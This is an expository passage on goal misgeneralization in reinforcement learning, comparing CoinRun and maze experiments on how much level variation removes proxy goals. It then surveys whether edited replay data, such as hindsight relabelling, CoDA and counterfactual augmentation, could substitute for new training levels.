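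Fixed sampling did badly at every size. PLR and ACCEL again trained on the distinguishing levels more often than the generator produced them, and in some cases the agent learned to find cheese anywhere. This success does not follow from the theorem, because the test levels lay outside the set the adversary could choose from. An agent that looked for cheese only near the corner would have had no regret in training. Where agents generalised further, their inductive biases must have favoured the more general rule.

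In CoinRun, Shah and colleagues had more success with coins confined to a narrow zone, but they varied the coin's position in every training level. Here most levels still had the cheese exactly in the corner, so the variation was rare as well as narrow.

### Why the thresholds do not transfer

In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels removed most of the failures, while fixed sampling needed 10% in two of the mazes and 1% in the third. All these experiments used PPO, the same discount factor and similar networks, so the differences must come largely from the games and from how the researchers set up and scored them.

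Some of the gap comes from measuring different things. Langosco and colleagues counted how often an agent missed the coin and ran to the end, whereas the maze experiments measured average return and looked for the share at which it was no longer reduced. The same agent may therefore appear nearly fixed by one measure and only half fixed by the other.

The same share can also reduce a proxy-seeking agent's reward by different amounts in different environments. A CoinRun agent that runs right picks up many misplaced coins by accident, whereas a mouse that sits in the corner gets nothing when the cheese is elsewhere. CoinRun's smaller loss suggests that it should need a larger share than Cheese in the Corner, but it needed a smaller one, so the size of the loss alone does not determine the share needed.

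How much variation is enough also depends on how the agent receives its observations. In the main Cheese on a Dish experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave the network six identical copies of the grid that marks the dish and only one of the grid that marks the cheese, to make the dish easier to learn. With a single copy of the dish grid, fixed sampling was fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were very rare. With more copies, fixed sampling was much more likely to produce a dish-seeking agent, while the regret-based methods did about as well as before.

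The levels, the rewards and the information available to the agent were the same in each version, so changing only the form of the observation changed how much structural variation the agent needed. This makes it harder to treat observation augmentation and structural randomization as solutions to entirely separate problems. An augmentation that made a proxy harder to pick out might reduce the share of levels needed to distinguish the proxy from the goal, although nobody appears to have tried it.

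It is hard to predict which features an agent will find easy to learn. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects in mazes, some with one goal and some with two in succession. When the agents later had to choose between unfamiliar objects, shape usually influenced them more than colour, and the cross influenced them more than any other shape. Langosco and colleagues' yellow-line agent had preferred colour to shape. If the ranking of colour and shape changes between two maze games, a threshold measured in one game is a poor guide to another.

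Brown and Young also found that goals from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even when the new goal shared nothing with the old one. A designer who adds distinguishing levels only after noticing a problem may therefore need more of them than one who includes them from the start. The threshold experiments did not test this because they kept the mixture constant throughout training.

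### What the designer still has to supply

Regret-based methods partly address the complaint that designers cannot anticipate every proxy. PLR and ACCEL use high regret to pick out the levels where heading for the corner fails, so designers do not have to identify that proxy in advance. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that such levels are available for training, which is often reasonable in a simulator with adjustable layouts. Where it is not, the agent would need another source of information, such as an expert it can ask.

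They also assume that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels, which is true in CoinRun. But suppose a designer had placed the reward at the right-hand wall as a proxy for the coin. This would do no harm in default levels, but once the coin moved, the agent would learn to leave it behind. An adversary that selects levels for high regret could make this worse, because it would calculate regret from the faulty reward and select levels where the agent went for the coin. Designers are also least likely to have checked the reward in rare and unusual levels.

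## Whether stored experience can be edited instead of building new levels

Moving the coin takes a level generator that can put it somewhere else. A designer with a real robot, or with only an archive of past episodes, may not have one. But many RL algorithms learn from stored transitions, each of which records a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. A program can move the goal or an object in such a record, work out what the reward would have been, and train the agent on the result. (ACCEL also makes edits, but to levels, which the agent then has to play.)

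At the junction where an agent turns left or right to find a coin, a stored record might show that the agent turned right, where the coin was, and earned 1. Editing a copy of the record to put the coin on the left changes the reward to 0, because the turn stays the same. If the agent also turned left at some point and earned 0, the same edit changes that reward to 1. Together, the two edited records contain the same information as a new level with the coin on the left.

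### Hindsight relabelling

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known method of this kind, to train robots on tasks that give no credit for getting close. The policy receives a goal as an input, such as the target position for a box. The paper uses the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right but would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

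After each episode, the program stores every transition twice, once with its original goal and once with a goal the agent reached, such as the box's final position. The second copy changes only the goal and the reward. It is still valid because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not what those actions do, so the recorded states and action remain accurate.

Lin, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards More Sample Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning with Data Augmentation*, write a typical reward for such tasks as

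R = 1[d(s′, g) ≤ ε] − 1.

The bracket equals 1 if the object ends up within distance ε of the goal g, and 0 otherwise, so the reward is 0 for success and −1 for failure. In a hypothetical example with ε = 0.05, a push moves a box from (0.10, 0.00) to (0.12, 0.00), where the episode ends.

| Version of the transition | Goal | Distance from box to goal | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | (0.30, 0.10) | 0.206 | −1 |
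| Relabelled with the position reached | (0.12, 0.00) | 0 | 0 |
| Relabelled with a nearby position | (0.14, 0.02) | 0.028 | 0 |

The last row shows Lin and colleagues' variant, which picks a random goal close to the one reached. The push still succeeds for the new goal because the task counts anything within ε of the goal as a success. They also reflected whole trajectories in vertical planes through the robot's workspace. In preliminary tests on three simulated tasks, combining the two methods made learning much faster than hindsight relabelling alone.

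Relabelling can let an agent learn tasks it otherwise fails to learn. In one test, the agent had to turn a string of n bits into a target string by flipping one bit at a time. A standard algorithm succeeded only up to n = 13, but with relabelling it succeeded up to n = 50.

Relabelling stored experience with a new goal requires a program that can compute the reward for any goal and identify from a state which goal the agent has reached. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, still list the first requirement as an assumption. They note that the second fails for goals such as washing the dishes, which many different states satisfy. Their method learns about every goal from every transition, so it doesn't have to choose one, but it still needs a reward function for each goal. In a generated game with 512 goals, it ran 264 times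 as fast as relabelling each transition 512 times.

For a goal-level proxy, the choice of new goal is critical. A CoinRun agent that always runs right only reaches places on its rightward path. If the program moves the coin to a point on that path, going right still collects it, so the edited record does not count against the proxy. For an edited record to count against it, the agent must sometimes have gone elsewhere, or the program must put the coin somewhere the agent did not go.

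*Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) partly avoids this limit. It keeps a recorded state and action, replaces what came next with a continuation generated by a learned model, and takes new goals from that continuation. These goals can lie off the recorded path, but their quality depends on how accurately the model predicts what happens in places the recordings may barely cover.

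### Moving the agent, the goal or the whole scene

Corrado and Hanna (2023), in *Understanding when Dynamics-Invariant Data Augmentations Benefit Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Updates*, study a broader class of edits. They call a transition valid if it could really happen and has the correct reward:

p(s′ | s, a) > 0 and r = r(s, a).

An augmentation is dynamics-invariant if it always turns valid transitions into valid transitions, as hindsight relabelling does. Experiments on a simple navigation task, where an agent has to reach a point on a plane, used two others. One moves the agent to a random position and recomputes the reward. The other rotates the agent, the goal and the direction of movement together, which leaves the reward unchanged. In four tasks with a simulated robot arm, the augmentation replaced the goal with a random one.

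In the navigation task, doubling the data by moving the agent was almost as good as collecting eight times as much real experience. In the arm tasks, random goals sped up learning, but collecting twice as much real experience generally did as well or better.

Corrado and Hanna tested whether the edits help by increasing coverage, the range of situations in the data, or reward density, the share of transitions in which the agent succeeds. They used edits that always placed the new goal too far from the object to count as a success. In three of the four arm tasks, these edits worked as well as ordinary random goals, so coverage alone explained the benefit. Successes also helped in the fourth arm task, block pushing, and in the navigation task. Adding too many successes slowed learning in some tasks.

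This is encouraging for correcting a proxy, because an edit that puts the coin where the agent did not go also produces a failure. However, the agents in these experiments had real successes in their unedited data, but a CoinRun agent's only real successes would be at the right-hand wall.

In a further experiment on generalization to new goals, agents trained on three of the arm tasks with goals in one quadrant of the usual range and were tested on the whole range. Edits that increased coverage improved success. With equal amounts of real and edited data, agents did about as well when none of the edits produced a success as when some did. Raising the reward density had little effect.

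In the navigation task, reward density mattered much more for generalization. Edits that produced no successes helped about as much as doubling the real experience, but when 5% of the edits produced a success, agents did better than with eight times as much real experience.

The quadrant test resembles the maze experiments in which the cheese stayed near one corner during training. If the random goals came from the whole range, as the general definition of the edit suggests, the agents practised on the missing quadrants through edited records, without the simulator ever putting a goal there. This would suit a designer who has no level generator. But the test measured only success rates, so a failed agent might have pushed the block towards the familiar quadrant, which would suggest a wrong goal, or it might just have pushed badly. The policy also received the goal's position as an input,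 and the goal varied within the quadrant, so a habit of always pushing the block to the same place would already have failed often in training.

The amount of edited data matters too. When Corrado and Hanna generated two edited transitions per training update, agents learned nothing on a task that involved picking up a block, but with 16 per update, agents could reach 100% success. A negative result from a single setting would therefore be weak evidence that editing can't correct a proxy.

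### Recombining parts of two transitions

Relabelling moves only the goal. Pitis, Creager and Garg (2020), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics*, describe a method, CoDA, that can also change the objects around the agent. It relies on the fact that most objects do not affect each other most of the time. Two billiard balls on opposite sides of a table, for example, move independently until they collide. CoDA works as follows:

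1. It takes two stored transitions and works out which parts of the world are affecting each other in each one.
2. It picks a part that is independent of everything else in both, such as one ball.
3. It replaces that part's before and after states in the first transition with those from the second.
4. It checks that the part is still independent in the new combination, and discards the result if not. A ball that lands on top of another ball would fail this check.

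If n transitions each divide into m independent parts, those parts can be combined in nᵐ ways, so 1,000 transitions with two parts each could give a million combinations.

Pitis and colleagues tested CoDA on a version of Pong with a fixed set of recorded transitions. With 25,000 transitions, adding an equal number of recombined ones raised the success rate from 13% to 44%. With 250,000, it rose from 78% to 85%. In two tasks where a robot arm moves pucks or blocks, CoDA roughly doubled the learning speed of an agent that already used hindsight relabelling. For these tasks, the researchers hand-coded a rule that objects more than 10 centimetres apart do not interact.

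CoDA probably could not fix the Pong shortcut in which an agent infers the ball's position from the opponent's paddle. The opponent follows the ball, so the paddle's next position depends on it, and a correct check for interactions would reject any swap that separated the two. A coin in CoinRun is easier to move because it stays still and affects nothing until the character touches it.

Working out which objects interact is the hard part. In *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, Armengol Urpí, Bagatella and colleagues (2024) simplify it by assuming that objects rarely affect each other, so the program only has to estimate which objects the robot's action is affecting. It can then replace the states of the other objects with states from other recordings. In their example, a robot that learns from demonstrations that always open the microwave before the cabinet may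 be unable to open the cabinet when the microwave is closed. Taking the microwave's state from another recording adds examples in which the cabinet is opened while the microwave is closed. They report that the method made policies more robust in unfamiliar configurations, but acknowledge that a small fraction of the edited transitions may be impossible.

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing is not Believing*, come closest to testing whether edits can break a misleading correlation in the state. Their method replaces the value of one variable in a recorded state with a very different value from an otherwise similar state. A learned model then predicts the next state and the reward. They built eight driving and robot-arm tasks whose correlations changed at test time. In one, traffic was heavy by day and absent in the evening during training, and the reverse during testing. In others,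 both correlated variables mattered to the task, such as the positions of a door and its handle.

Scores are scaled so that an ordinary agent scores 1 under the training conditions. Once the correlations changed, that agent scored between 0.08 and 0.81, while agents trained with the edits scored between 0.61 and 1.04. On the door task, the edits raised the score from 0.08 to 0.61. A later version of CoDA, which had only an approximate account of what affects what, scored at most 0.50. It also did worse than the ordinary agent under the training conditions, so wrong assumptions about independence can hurt performance.

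### What an edit needs that a crop does not

| Method | What it changes | Reward in the new record | What must be independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight relabelling | The goal | Recomputed | The goal and the effects of actions |
| Moving the agent | The agent's position | Recomputed | The agent's position and the effects of actions |
| Recombination | One or more objects | Recomputed | Those objects and the rest of the world, at that moment |
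| Image crop | The picture | Copied | Only the picture and the right action |

The designer can crop a stored image without a reward function, because the old reward still applies, and without knowing which objects are touching, because none of them moves. But cropping can't replace editing, because it leaves the situation unchanged. Corrado and Hanna point out that image transformations keep the meaning of the original observation, so they don't really add new situations.

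The reward function is what tells the agent that the coin matters and the wall does not. Some of these methods learn it from the data, including Ding and colleagues' method and CoDA in the Pong experiment. That would be a serious weakness in default CoinRun, where a learned reward model could predict every recorded reward from the character's closeness to the wall. If the program then moved the coin, the model might still assign the reward to the wall, and the edited records would reinforce the proxy. So the designer would need to supply the true rule. (Swapping objects in robot images, as Xing and colleagues did, avoids this problem because those policies copy recorded actions and use no reward.)

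### Training on states the agent would not normally visit

An agent can also get more varied data from its existing levels by visiting more states in each. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues argue in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2026) that this works like data augmentation even when the extra states are irrelevant to the best route.

They illustrate this with a cross-shaped level where the agent starts at the end of one arm and has to reach the centre. Each of the four training levels has a different starting arm and background colour. An agent that follows only the best routes always sees the same colour with the same action, so it can learn to act on colour alone. If it also visits the other arms in each level, every colour appears with every action, and colour no longer predicts the action. An ordinary PPO agent solved all four levels but failed on a new colour,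 while one that trained on the extra states could handle it without any change to the training images.

Adding random transitions to the training data of an agent in a four-room maze slightly improved its performance in new mazes but increased the average error in its Q-values. Random exploration often leads to states where the agent has rarely tried the actions its policy would choose, so it bootstraps from poor estimates. To fit the resulting wrong targets, the network may have to rely on irrelevant details, which replaces the old spurious correlations with new ones.

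Weltevrede and colleagues' remedy, Explore-Go, starts each training episode with a random number of exploratory steps, which it leaves out of the main agent's training data. The agent then tries to solve the level from wherever those steps end. It therefore follows its own policy from unusual places, and its value estimates there become more accurate. In the four-room maze, a method that explores throughout training covered more of the maze than Explore-Go but had larger value errors and did worse in new mazes. The researchers acknowledge that these results do not fully isolate or prove a trade-off between coverage and accuracy.

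Edited transitions may have the same drawback. If a program moves the coin to a ledge that the agent has never reached, the training target depends on the value of heading for that ledge, which the agent has had no chance to learn.

Exploring more states would not be enough to correct "go right" in default CoinRun. The coin is always at the right-hand end, so going right is the best policy from almost any starting point.

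### Whether anyone has tested this on a wrong goal

None of these studies tested a goal-level proxy. A test that meets the standard of Abdel Sadek and colleagues would need training levels where the proxy earns nearly the full reward, test levels where it does not, and a record of where the agent goes when it fails. The studies show that edits can speed up learning, extend skills to new goals and break misleading correlations between parts of the state. It is an inference that edits could also replace levels with a moved coin. This inference is reasonable for methods that move the goal and recompute the reward from the true rule, but weak for methods that learn the reward.

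The maze with cheese in the corner would be a good place to test whether stored experience can be edited. The agent observes a set of grids, so moving the cheese means clearing one cell of the cheese grid and filling another in the states before and after the action. The reward depends only on whether the mouse has reached the cheese, so it can be recomputed from the edited states. The agent would need an algorithm that can learn from edited records, which standard PPO is not designed to do.

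CoinRun would be harder to edit, because the program would have to remove the coin from each image, fill in the background and draw the coin elsewhere. Keys and Chests would be harder still. If the program added a key to the agent's path, the agent would have picked it up, so every later record in the episode would need a different inventory and perhaps another open chest.
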